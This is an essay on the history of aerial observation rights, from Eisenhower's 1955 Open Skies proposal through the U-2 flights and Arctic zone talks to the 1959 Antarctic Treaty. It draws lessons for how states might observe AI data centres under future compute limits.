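# Aerial observation rights from Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal to the Antarctic Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, and what they suggest for observing AI data centres

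## What a right of aerial observation is

A right of aerial observation is permission from one state, usually given by treaty, for another to fly over its territory and look at or photograph what is below. The flights are meant to check whether the state below is keeping an agreement, or to reassure other states that it is not preparing to attack them. The state that makes the flight is the observing party, and the state it flies over is the observed party. Both know that the flight is taking place, which separates aerial observation from spying.

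At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and let each country photograph the other from the air. Moscow refused this offer, known as the Open Skies proposal. On 1 December 1959 both countries and ten others signed the Antarctic Treaty, whose Article VII(4) allows aerial observation "at any time" over any or all areas of Antarctica. The NATO and former Warsaw Pact states signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. Since 1 January 2002, that treaty has opened its members' own territory to unarmed observation aircraft.

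Large AI models depend on data centres full of specialised chips. If states ever agreed to limit those data centres, each would want to know whether the others were keeping to the limit. The question of how much they could learn from outside has revived interest in the history of aerial observation rights.

### Airspace and outer space

An observing aircraft needs permission because a state controls the air above its land. Article 1 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, recognises every state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its own airspace. The wording covers even states that never joined, so the drafters were recording a rule they believed already existed. Under Article 3, aircraft in military, customs or police service may not fly over another country without authorisation "by special agreement or otherwise", and a treaty on aerial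 observation is one such agreement. Permission to fly does not include permission to photograph, because Article 36 lets each state prohibit or regulate cameras in aircraft over its territory. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, restated the rule in December 2025.

The Soviet Union joined the convention only in 1970, but its government complained about foreign overflights long before, as Sislin and Caddell recount in *From U-2 to CORONA* (2017). Soviet leaders remembered June 1941, when the German air force, having photographed its targets from above, devastated the Soviet air force.

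Outer space, by contrast, is free for all states to use, and no state may claim sovereignty over any part of it, according to the summary of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty by UNOOSA, the UN's space affairs office. A state can therefore fly a satellite over any country without permission. The treaty does not set the height at which airspace ends. Proposals in a 1970 legal review cited by Sislin and Caddell ranged from 12 miles to infinity.

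States could have settled on a different rule. Lai, a historian of space law, traces the freedom of space to a narrower American aim, a right for satellites to pass over other nations' territory. Eisenhower's officials planned to establish that right with a harmless scientific satellite, hoping that nobody would object and that reconnaissance satellites could follow. The Soviet Union set the precedent first, when Sputnik, launched on 4 October 1957, crossed borders without provoking a diplomatic protest. Four days later, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, remarked that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", according to NASA's history of the episode.

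The Soviet Union accepted this consequence gradually. In 1963 its diplomats at the United Nations sought a ban on gathering intelligence by satellite, while its premier, Nikita Khrushchev, was telling foreign visitors that each side already photographed the other from orbit. Sislin and Caddell conclude that the Soviet and American governments both expected to gain more from free access to space than they would lose. So the law treats a camera twenty kilometres up very differently from one two hundred kilometres up because of what the two superpowers wanted around 1960, even though the cameras may record much the same things.

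### Overflight, satellites and inspection on the ground

A government that wants to look into another country without sending anyone in on the ground has three main options.

Covert overflight means flying without permission and hoping to escape detection or interception. After Moscow rejected the Open Skies proposal, Eisenhower authorised flights over the Soviet Union by the U-2, a spy plane built to fly above the reach of air defences. Soviet radar tracked the U-2 from the beginning, according to Sislin and Caddell, and American officials never doubted that the flights broke an established norm. The photographs were enormously valuable to Washington but did nothing to reassure Moscow. In May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down Francis Gary Powers's aircraft, and the dispute overshadowed a four-power summit in Paris.

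A right of aerial observation provides for overflight with the observed party's consent. That party knows in advance that an aircraft is coming and, under the Open Skies Treaty, can also see the pictures. BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre, points out that satellites also reach all of a country's territory, but argues that a state makes a political gesture by opening its entire airspace. A state does not choose whether satellites pass over it. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that in 1955 the Soviet government equated even consented overflights with espionage and thought the United States had more to gain.

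Advance notice gives the observed party time to hide things. *Open Skies*, a 1996 introduction to the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists, warned American companies that power sources, ventilation systems and cooling ponds could reveal proprietary information to a skilled analyst. It suggested covering sensitive items or moving them indoors before a flight.

National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it uses without the observed state's help. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that the phrase is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services can supply, and that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. The term has legal weight all the same. As the arms control analyst Michael Krepon noted, the first agreements to protect monitoring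 satellites were the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and its companion agreement on offensive weapons. Article XII of the 1972 treaty has three parts:

- each side shall use its national technical means to check compliance, in a manner consistent with international law;
- neither side may interfere with the other's means;
- neither side may deliberately conceal things in ways that impede them, although this does not require any change in current construction practices.

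Later nuclear treaties between the two countries carried similar pledges. The last of them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that Washington had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's limits informally. The commitment not to interfere with national technical means lapsed with the treaty, though satellites remain free to pass overhead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that analysts could now read interference with an early warning satellite as the start of an attack.

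On-site inspection, unlike all of these, puts people or instruments at the site itself, often inside the building. Inspectors may stay permanently at a factory gate, as they did at missile plants under US–Soviet treaties, or visit for a few days, on a schedule or at short notice. Some treaties let a party that suspects another of a violation request a challenge inspection, which UNIDIR calls the most contentious type. Inspectors can learn things that no aircraft can, so treaties restrict the equipment they bring, the measurements they take and the time they spend, and may let the host cover objects that the treaty does not concern. Officials often describe the ideal inspection as "anytime anywhere", but UNIDIR judges that this is rarely achieved or even desirable. Antarctica is an exception on paper, since its treaty gives observers on the ground "complete access at any time", as the National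 Academies' *Governance Structures* notes.

### Verification and confidence-building

The same photograph can serve two purposes, and the difference between them affects what a successful flight would be.

UNIDIR defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying with an agreement. It requires a stated limit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for instance, allowed no more than one hundred interceptor launchers in a deployment area, and an analyst could compare that limit with a count from satellite photographs. Verification usually starts with declarations, in which each party reports the location, number and type of the things the treaty restricts. Other parties then have to check that the declared sites match their descriptions and look for undeclared sites, which a state should have reported but did not. Even an imperfect search is useful,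 because a state considering cheating can never be certain that nobody will notice, and UNIDIR counts that uncertainty as a deterrent. But detection has to come early enough for the other parties to respond.

Confidence-building does not require limits on arms or forces. Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a lexicon that accompanies the UNIDIR handbook, explain that confidence-building measures try to change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions, whereas other arms control tries to change what they are able to do. Intentions are hard to judge because preparations for defence and for attack look alike, so each side may arm or even strike first out of fear. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 included an early European measure that required states to announce manoeuvres of 25,000 or more troops 21 days ahead. It did not change the size of any army,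 but it made it harder to launch a surprise attack under cover of an exercise.

The three instruments differ in whether they serve reassurance, verification or both. Accounts of the 1955 proposal disagree. FAS describes an offer meant to reassure each country that the other was not preparing to attack, while the Council on Foreign Relations describes flights to verify compliance with future arms control agreements. No such agreement existed in 1955, so at first the flights could only have reassured. Observation under the Antarctic Treaty is clearly for verification, because the treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in Antarctica and observers can look for them. The Open Skies Treaty has both aims. Its preamble, in the text published by the Government of Canada, mentions monitoring arms control agreements alongside conflict prevention and crisis management, although according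 to a history from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the treaty was meant to build confidence from the very beginning.

An observation flight may reassure a neighbour by showing that no army is massing at the border, even if it misses one hidden battalion. But if the flight is meant to check compliance with a ban, a single missed facility may be the whole violation. Evidence that observation flights improved relations between states is therefore weak evidence that they would detect cheating.

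### AI data centres

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers using an enormous quantity of data. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips or more, working together for weeks or months. Analysts often measure a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A site with 10,000 H100s draws roughly 10 megawatts, or about one kilowatt per chip including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. That is enough power for some eight thousand American homes.

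These physical demands explain why an agreement might limit data centres. Anyone can copy software or data in minutes, and a camera cannot detect the copy, but chips occupy floor space and need a large electricity supply. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which cooling equipment must remove from the building. People who propose international limits on AI often start from computing capacity because a government can count chips, restrict their sale and cap the power that a site may draw. The cooling plant and power connections stand mostly in the open, much like the features that FAS warned American companies about in 1996.

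Observation from outside is also less intrusive for the observed state than inspection. An inspector in a data centre might learn how a company arranges its chips, who its customers are and, in the worst case, how to steal a model. UNIDIR describes a similar problem in chemical plants, where inspectors looking for weapons mostly see lawful business and pick up commercial information in the process. Rival governments might refuse each other's inspectors but still tolerate an aircraft, and they have no practical way to stop commercial or military satellites passing over.

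In July 1962 Khrushchev told the American ambassador that he had seen Soviet satellite photographs of airfields and factories, and that they did not show what the planes were for or what the factories made. The problem is greater for a data centre, where the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. A ban on concealment like the one agreed in 1972 would not help much either, because that ban did not cover ordinary construction practices, and servers are ordinarily housed indoors.

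### What kinds of evidence exist

Diplomatic archives from the 1950s record what each government wanted, feared and was willing to trade. They are the best guide to why Moscow rejected flights over its own territory but accepted them over Antarctica four years later. They cannot show whether flights over the Soviet Union would have worked, because none took place with Soviet consent. The treaty texts set out the observing party's exact rights, and flight and inspection records show what states did with those rights, including refusals and quarrels as well as routine missions. All of this material concerns military activity, and none of it measures how well anyone can see a data centre.

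Case studies and detection tests assess how well analysts can use images to observe data centres. In a case study, an analyst examines images of a known data centre to determine such things as its size, likely power draw or construction progress. The analyst knows where to look and usually who owns the site, so even an excellent result does not show that the same analyst could have found it unaided. In a detection test, the testers withhold the answers and count how many real sites the searcher finds, how many it misses and how many ordinary warehouses or factories it mistakes for data centres. False alarms are a serious problem when the search covers a whole country, because ordinary buildings vastly outnumber data centres and even a small error rate can produce more suspected sites than anyone could follow up.

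The argument from precedent is that states which once accepted observation of their most sensitive military sites might accept it for data centres. This is evidence about whether governments would agree to such flights, but not about what a camera would detect from overhead. Its strength depends on how closely governments' reasons for agreeing in 1959 and 1992 match the reasons they would have now.

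## The diplomatic record of 1955 to 1958: Open Skies proposed and refused

### How the idea reached Eisenhower

On 10 May 1955 the United States, Britain and France invited the Soviet Union to a summit in Geneva, which left American officials about ten weeks to prepare a proposal. Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to Eisenhower, gathered a panel of experts at the Quantico marine base in Virginia. According to Jane Boulden's *Open Skies: The 1955 Proposal and its Current Revival* (1990), the panel started from a forecast that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in most kinds of military strength but that its lead might shrink over the next five years. The panel therefore wanted a proposal that would test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If Moscow failed the test, Washington could begin a large programme of military spending to stay ahead.

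Inspection suited this purpose because the panel thought no disarmament agreement would be worth much without it, and because the Soviet government was secretive. Max Millikan of MIT suggested that each country inspect the other from the air, an idea he had heard at a meeting on arms control. The panel's report of 10 June recommended two agreements. The first provided for mutual inspection of military installations and weapons, with no limits on arms until both sides had learned whether inspection worked. The second would have let aircraft of any nationality fly freely over any country for peaceful purposes, overturning the rule that each state controls its own airspace. Eisenhower's offer at Geneva did not include this general freedom of flight.

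The report had a cool reception. In an internal memorandum, *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel* (1955), Lieutenant Colonel Corso complained that the report's unrealistic proposals cancelled out its good points. He particularly disliked the premise that Soviet leaders were acting from fear of American strength. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, worried that the president might propose something for the sake of the moment and regret it later. Dulles also kept Rockefeller at a distance. When Rockefeller asked on 12 July to attend a NATO meeting in Paris before the summit, Dulles noted that he doubted he could fit him in.

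Rockefeller went to Paris anyway, where he won over Admiral Arthur Radford, the most senior American military officer, and Robert Anderson, the second-ranking official at the Pentagon. On 19 July the group in Paris recommended the idea to Eisenhower by telegram. By the evening of 20 July Dulles also supported it. According to Boulden, he had been persuaded that the proposal had "drama and substance" and carried no risk for the United States.

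*Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (Dulles, 1955) is the frankest surviving statement of what the Americans expected to gain from the plan. In this secret message to his deputy in Washington, Dulles explained the plan and reported that the military advisers agreed "we would gain more information than would Soviets". The Americans would have gained more from an equal exchange because Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about the United States from its newspapers, maps and trade journals, whereas American planners knew little about the Soviet interior.

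### The offer of 21 July 1955

Eisenhower spoke on the afternoon of 21 July, partly from a text and partly off the cuff. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* preserves the full speech. He began with the limits of inspection. American scientists had found no method that would make certain a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons, he said, and many past disarmament plans had promised more than inspectors could check. He then addressed the Soviet delegates directly and proposed two steps that the two countries could take at once:

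- each would give the other "a complete blueprint" of its military establishments, from one end of the country to the other;
- each would provide the other with facilities for aerial photography, and the visitors could take as many pictures as they liked and carry them home to study.

Eisenhower said his proposal would protect both countries against a great surprise attack and make a fuller system of inspection and disarmament easier to reach. He called it "but a beginning". Later accounts ascribe two purposes to the flights, and both appear in the speech. The flights would reassure each side immediately and test the methods that a later disarmament treaty would need.

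The other leaders also made proposals. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, repeated a proposal of 10 May to place inspectors at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they could see an army assembling. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, suggested joint inspection of the forces on either side of the line dividing Europe. Edgar Faure of France wanted governments to publish their military budgets and programmes and let inspectors check them. Each proposal would have revealed a different kind of information, and the Soviet one would have revealed the least about areas away from the main transport routes.

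At the end of August 1955 the Americans gave a UN disarmament subcommittee a more detailed outline. The blueprints would list the strength, command structure and location of all major forces, along with every military plant and installation. The two sides would exchange similar kinds of information simultaneously, starting with the less sensitive. Observers on the ground would check the lists, an addition borrowed from the Soviet plan. Each country would fly its own aircraft over the other as often as it wished, with a representative of the observed country aboard.

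The flying was feasible with the equipment of the time. In a 1958 paper, *The Role of Photogrammetry in an "Open Skies" Program*, Whitmore, the chief topographic engineer of the US Geological Survey, gave the example of a jet at about 47,000 feet with a standard mapping camera, which could add some 50,000 square miles of new coverage in a day of good weather. At that rate, one complete survey of the Soviet Union's roughly 8.5 million square miles would take around 170 aircraft-days. But one inch on those photographs would represent about a mile and a half on the ground. They would show railways, airfields and building work, which an analyst could use to decide where an aircraft should take closer pictures. Whitmore dismissed the popular belief that repeated enlargement could reveal people drinking tea on a patio, because enlarging a print can't recover an object that the film didn't record.

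### The Soviet objections

Bulganin responded politely to the speech, but Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, rejected the proposal that evening when he spoke to Eisenhower at the buffet. According to Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, Khrushchev's reaction was "100 percent negative". He argued that the flights would only let each country's intelligence service confirm the fragmentary information it already had, while leaving armaments at their present level or even allowing them to grow. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war Zhukov would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that this was true in time of war.

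Eisenhower meant the remark as an argument for his plan, but it also explains why the Soviet leaders disliked the plan. Photographs that would reassure the United States in peacetime would guide its bombers in a war. The Soviet government made this charge in full on 27 August 1957, in reply to a later Western proposal. It accused American and NATO commanders of seeking the location of the Soviet Union's "most important industrial and communications centers" to prepare an attack.

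American documents do not show any such intention, but they support part of the reasoning. The blueprints were to include the locations of military plants, and Whitmore thought that low-altitude photographs could reveal an oil refinery's capacity. The Quantico panel had assumed that the United States was the stronger power. Secrecy about where its forces were helped protect the weaker side, and cancelling the agreement after the first survey would not restore that protection.

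Bulganin also argued, in a speech to the Supreme Soviet in early August 1955, that aerial photography would not work because both countries were so vast that "one can conceal anything". The objections that flights would reveal too much and too little are compatible. Factories and rail yards are hard to move or hide, so a camera would record them as targets, but a state preparing a surprise attack could try to conceal the bombers or missiles that the flights were supposed to find. Whitmore answered that preparations for an all-out attack would be too extensive to hide, although he also listed the detection of hidden installations among the unsolved technical problems.

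In a letter to Eisenhower of 19 September 1955, Bulganin said he had no objection in principle to exchanging military information, but he wanted all states to submit it to an international control organisation. He also wrote that Eisenhower's plan "completely omits from consideration" forces and installations outside the United States and the Soviet Union. The omission mattered because American bombers could reach Soviet cities from airfields in Britain and North Africa, while the Soviet Union had no comparable bases near the United States. Even if Soviet aircraft had photographed all American territory, they would have missed some of the forces that worried Moscow most.

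On 7 October 1955 the United States proposed extending aerial inspection to other countries, so that it would cover American bases overseas. Four days later Eisenhower added that he could accept the Soviet ground inspectors too (*Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, 1955). Moscow still refused, and Bulganin declined aerial inspection again in a letter of 1 February 1956. A month later Eisenhower repeated that supervision should extend to the forces both countries kept abroad, provided that the host nations agreed (*Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, 1956). Part of the offer therefore depended on governments that had not joined the negotiation.

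The concession on bases did not change the Soviet answer, so bases were probably not the main obstacle. The more fundamental disagreement was over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. The United States would not reduce its forces until inspectors had shown that they could detect cheating, while the Soviet Union would not admit aircraft until reductions were well under way. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told a conference in November 1955 that his government might consider aerial photography, but only at "the concluding stage" of cutting armaments and banning atomic weapons. Eisenhower's letter of March 1956 offered to stop adding to nuclear stockpiles once inspection was working satisfactorily, but he also wrote that the United States would keep very extensive military strength in the early phases. The American sequence required Moscow to give up its secrets before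 the United States disarmed, and the Soviet sequence required Washington to disarm before it could check whether Moscow had done the same.

### Sincere offer or propaganda?

The day after the speech, Khrushchev told a group that included Eisenhower that some people made proposals at conferences only for a propaganda advantage, knowing that others would turn them down. By his own account, Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev replied that he had not meant the president. Eisenhower told the story to his advisers a week later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

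Accounts differ on what Khrushchev thought of the proposal. In Bohlen's record of the buffet conversation, Khrushchev said he was convinced that Eisenhower was sincere. A week later, Eisenhower recalled Khrushchev calling the proposal impractical and primarily a propaganda move, and Eisenhower's 1963 memoir gives the phrase as "a bald espionage plot". Bohlen's account deserves the most weight because he was the American ambassador to Moscow and wrote soonest after the event. Still, Khrushchev may have said this only out of politeness, since he was speaking to Eisenhower in person.

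Several American documents support the suspicion that the offer was propaganda. In the telegram of 20 July, Dulles hoped that the offer's "spectacular appearance" might take away the advantage Moscow had from its slogan "ban the bomb". He told Washington to confide in only two or three leaders of Congress and to let nobody hint that the president had planned the move in advance. In August Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, doubted that direct talks would produce an agreement, according to a letter published by the State Department. He wanted an overwhelming UN vote to put pressure on Moscow through world opinion. In December the General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to urge progress on the plan, while American officials promoted it with an exhibition in New York.

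But the administration's private discussions and later planning suggest that it meant the offer seriously, even as it publicised it. At the National Security Council meeting on 28 July, Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat the president's plan as "a propaganda stunt". He wanted to send Moscow a detailed note and advised against criticising the Soviet government for at least a month. Eisenhower suggested accepting parts of the Soviet inspection plan if that would help. The Americans also discussed having Soviet aircraft overhead. Senator William Knowland feared that hundreds of them might drop nuclear bombs at the same moment during supposedly peaceful flights, and Dulles answered that the plan might need relatively few aircraft. Later, Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, set up eight task forces to design an inspection system, including one under General James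 Doolittle to study flights.

The documents suggest that Washington would have honoured the bargain if Moscow had accepted, but they do not show that American officials generally expected acceptance. The Quantico panel had designed the proposal to be useful either way, since it would bring intelligence if Moscow accepted and help to justify rearmament if Moscow refused. American willingness to honour the bargain also does not prove that the terms were fair. The United States was already fairly open and the Soviet Union was mostly closed, so Dulles knew that the United States would learn more from the exchange.

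### What the U-2 changed

When Eisenhower spoke in Geneva, engineers were already developing the U-2 to photograph the Soviet Union, a project he had approved in November 1954. Boulden finds no evidence that Eisenhower made the proposal as legal cover for flights he intended to order anyway. The dates fit either view, but the months of work on a separate inspection system are evidence that the offer was not only a cover.

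The first U-2 crossed Soviet territory on 4 July 1956. Eisenhower alone decided on overflights, according to a note on an Intelligence Advisory Committee memorandum in the State Department's *Organization of U.S. Intelligence*. He was nervous about them from the start. Goodpaster (1956), in *Memorandum for the Record*, recorded an instruction he gave by telephone that week. If the CIA learned that the Soviet Union had discovered or tracked any flight, it was to suspend the operation until Eisenhower could consult Dulles and Dulles's brother Allen, who ran the agency. Allen Dulles and Richard Bissell, the official in charge of the U-2, pointed out that reports normally took at least thirty-six hours to arrive. Soviet radar was already tracking the aircraft, and Moscow protested on 10 July.

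In 1955 the Soviet Union could refuse Eisenhower's offer and expect to keep most of its interior out of view. Once the flights began in July 1956, refusal no longer guaranteed this. The United States could collect much of the information it had wanted from Open Skies without opening its own airspace or accepting limits on its bases, while Soviet aircraft obtained no matching view of America. Washington therefore had less to gain from an agreement, although Eisenhower's order shows that covert flights had political drawbacks that agreed flights would have avoided.

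The U-2 flights must have made the charge of espionage easier for Moscow to believe. Soviet commanders watched American reconnaissance aircraft on radar while American diplomats argued that reconnaissance would build trust. Yet the flights did not end Soviet interest in a deal, because the Soviet government made its first offer of partial aerial photography four months after they began. No document establishes whether the flights encouraged that offer.

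### From whole countries to zones

Earlier in 1956, the American delegation had proposed a small joint test of air and ground inspection in an area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles with no sensitive installations. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, objected that the Americans had again separated control from disarmament. In October Eisenhower was still complaining in public about the fate of his original plan. He told Bulganin that "you rejected" even that first step.

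On 17 November 1956, in a declaration attached to a letter about the fighting in Egypt, Bulganin offered to consider aerial photography in part of Europe. The area would extend 800 kilometres east and west of the line between NATO and Warsaw Pact forces. Eisenhower replied that his government was studying the idea carefully and would discuss it. Over the next two years, the argument moved from whether to allow flights to where to allow them.

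| Date | Proposed by | Area open to aerial inspection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 1956 | Soviet Union | 800 km on each side of the dividing line in Europe | Led to talks on zones |
| 9 April 1957 | United States | Europe from 5° to 30° east, north of 45° north; Alaska and part of the Soviet Far East | Moscow proposed different boundaries |
| 30 April 1957 | Soviet Union | A revised European zone ending at 54° north; about 7.1 million km² each of Soviet and US territory | Washington objected to the European boundaries |
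| 2 August 1957 | Canada, France, Britain and the United States | All of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, or only the Arctic; in either case with a zone in Europe | Moscow rejected it on 27 August |
| 28 April 1958 | United States | The Arctic, Alaska and the far north-east of Siberia | Moscow vetoed it on 2 May |

The Soviet offer of 30 April 1957 shows how hard it was to define a fair exchange. Moscow would open 7,129,000 square kilometres of its territory in return for 7,063,000 of the United States, covering Alaska and everything west of the Mississippi. The two areas were almost equal in size, but they amounted to about a third of the Soviet Union and roughly three-quarters of the United States. The Soviet part lay in the east, far from most of the country's industry. The Soviet government also complained that the European zone proposed by the United States covered more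 of the Warsaw Pact than of NATO. Washington disliked the Soviet alternative because it was centred on the line dividing Germany, which the United States hoped to erase. Any zone in Europe would also need the consent of every country inside it.

For a few weeks a small agreement seemed possible. In *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation*, Stassen told Valerian Zorin, his Soviet counterpart in the UN talks, that he had authority to meet other delegations half-way on a first step. Controversy soon arose in Washington over whether Stassen's superiors had approved his positions. Dulles told reporters in May that he would accept any zone he could get quickly if it was large enough to be a real test. He suggested the Arctic, which had little political significance.

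The Western proposals of August 1957 were much broader. Dulles presented them on 2 August, offering Moscow a choice between opening the whole of North America and the Soviet Union, or only the territory north of the Arctic Circle. If Moscow chose the Arctic option, it would also have to accept a zone in Europe, the larger version of which ran from the Atlantic to 60 degrees east, roughly the line of the Urals. In its reply of 27 August, Moscow called the plan a "trick". Two days later the four governments submitted a working paper on the whole package anyway and described its provisions as "inseparable".

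The insistence on a package is hard to reconcile with Dulles's earlier eagerness for any substantial zone. It meant a disagreement over Germany could prevent an experiment in the Arctic. Stassen later urged the National Security Council to revise the terms and propose a smaller zone in central Europe and the western Soviet Union, which he thought had a very good chance of getting inspection started. Soviet delegates also set conditions at a conference on surprise attack in late 1958, offering flights over eastern Siberia and the western United States only if the West accepted a zone in Europe as well. They wanted each country's own crews to take the pictures, with representatives of the other side aboard, and a joint centre to interpret them. This would have given the observed country much more control than Eisenhower had proposed in 1955. The conference ended in December without an agreement.

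### The Arctic zone and the veto

A Soviet complaint revived the Arctic proposal in April 1958. Moscow told the UN Security Council that American bombers carrying nuclear weapons had repeatedly flown across the Arctic towards the Soviet Union after false alarms on the northern radar line. It asked the council to call on the United States to stop the flights. The American representative replied that Moscow had turned down an inspection system for the same region. The Soviet delegation withdrew its resolution in protest at how the meeting was run, and on 28 April the United States asked the council to consider an Arctic inspection zone.

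The proposal, which this time did not depend on Europe, would cover all the territory of Canada, Denmark, Norway, the United States and the Soviet Union north of the Arctic Circle, plus Alaska and nearby parts of Siberia. The resolution asked those governments only to begin technical discussions. Canada had already offered to open all or part of its territory in exchange for similar access to the Soviet Union. Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general, unusually spoke in favour, and said that such a scheme might provide "a first frail basis" for trust.

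The Soviet arguments had become harder to reconcile. In August 1957 Moscow dismissed flights over "barren, sparsely-inhabited stretches of the Arctic" as useless for disarmament or for preventing a surprise attack. In April 1958 it described the same region as the route by which American bombers threatened the Soviet Union. It then told the council that inspection there would do little against surprise attack and that the Americans wanted to use it for espionage. But Moscow consistently wanted the bomber flights to stop, and an inspection zone would have let it watch them without requiring the United States to end them.

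On 2 May 1958 ten of the council's eleven members voted for the American resolution, and the Soviet Union vetoed it. An American official told the press that the United States would not "continue to beat on a locked door" but would look for other proposals.

The American note inviting eleven other governments, including the Soviet Union, to a conference on Antarctica is also dated 2 May 1958, and Eisenhower announced it the next day. Officials had been preparing the invitation since before the Arctic debate, so it was not a response to the veto. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had factories, bomber bases or missile sites in Antarctica for the other's aircraft to photograph.

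## The Antarctic negotiating record: how aerial observation was accepted in 1959

### Inspection in American planning, January to May 1958

American officials took up the subject of inspection in Antarctica while dealing with a dispute over territory. Seven countries (Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway) claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims and recognised none. From July 1957 to December 1958, scientists from about 67 countries took part in the International Geophysical Year, a programme of coordinated observations of the earth and its atmosphere. Both superpowers ran bases in Antarctica, and the United States had to decide what it wanted to happen there when the programme ended.

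On 10 January 1958, Ambassador Paul Daniels, Dulles's special adviser on Antarctica, suggested to the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an international regime might provide assurances against military use of the continent. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), he also asked whether the Soviet Union would be "better controlled in or out" of the regime. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, was more worried about ownership. The navy was spending heavily on its base at McMurdo, which New Zealand claimed, and Burke feared that the United States was "building a house on someone else's lot".

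In February, the intelligence agencies partly answered Daniels's question. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958) predicted that the Soviet Union would probably stay away from a conference if the United States claimed territory first. If the United States made no claim and proposed to keep military activity off the continent, the Soviet Union would probably attend, although the details would be hard to settle. It would probably ignore any regime set up without it and carry on as before.

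The National Security Council had this estimate when it discussed Antarctica in March. By then Dulles, who had first hoped to exclude the Soviet Union, saw no way to remove it without force. If Soviet expeditions stayed, the other countries would need a way to check what they did. The council's minutes show that Eisenhower foresaw a "tough inspection problem" once an agreement was in place. Donald Quarles thought the United States should conclude the agreement when it was ready to enforce it, not years earlier.

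Daniels wrote most of the invitation of 2 May 1958. *History of United States Policy in Antarctica* (Reynolds, 1963), a lecture by a State Department historian, reproduces its text. The invitation proposed a treaty that would guarantee freedom of research and "insure that Antarctica be used for peaceful purposes only". The treaty would also freeze the legal position, so that no country would gain or give up a claim while it lasted. The United States reserved its right to claim territory but did not exercise it. The intelligence agencies had thought this approach the most likely to bring Moscow to a conference.

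The note did not mention inspection, so a government could accept the invitation without committing itself to admit anyone's observers or aircraft. By contrast, the Arctic resolution that the Soviet Union vetoed on the same day had asked it to discuss only an inspection zone.

### Sixty secret meetings

Representatives of the twelve countries met sixty times in Washington before the conference opened in October 1959. Beck's *Fifty years on* describes these meetings as secret, lengthy and difficult. Beck's earlier article, *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59* (1985), uses the papers of Admiral Dufek, a former Antarctic projects officer at the US Defense Department, to follow the first 26 meetings and trace the origins of the draft treaty. The American delegation submitted draft articles at the 26th meeting, on 11 November 1958. One article provided for observers to check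 that countries were using Antarctica peacefully.

The number of observers was still unsettled the following spring. On 28 April 1959 Daniels and Yuri Filippov, the first secretary of the Soviet embassy, agreed that both governments might accept a treaty that set no limit. Two weeks later the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, invited Daniels to lunch and brought up Antarctica himself. Menshikov said he did not at that time foresee any major difficulties with the article on observers. Daniels's account, the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959), is the best evidence of when Moscow accepted inspection.

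They also discussed military personnel. The American draft let them take part in peaceful scientific work, and Daniels wanted to widen this to any peaceful purpose so that they could also carry out inspections. Menshikov called the idea new but gave no sign of disagreeing. Neither man mentioned aircraft in Daniels's account, but the role of military personnel mattered for aerial observation because the US Navy supplied the American expeditions and ran the airfield at McMurdo. If the treaty had kept military crews out of Antarctica, the United States would have found it much harder to fly observers there.

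After two more meetings with Soviet diplomats, on 12 and 14 May, Daniels concluded that the two governments still disagreed only about which other countries could join the treaty and how the parties would settle disputes. They had therefore agreed on the principle of inspection five months before the conference.

It is harder to establish who wrote the sentence on aerial observation. The article on observers existed by November 1958, but Daniels's memorandum does not show whether it already covered flights. An American probably wrote the sentence, because the United States submitted the draft articles and had asked for aerial inspection in successive negotiations since 1955. Several officials could have suggested it. A 1959 CIA memorandum describes a group of advisers, including Alan Neidle of the State Department's legal office, who helped prepare the American positions for the conference.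 The documents quoted here do not name the writer, and establish only that the clause was in the text by the time the twelve governments signed it.

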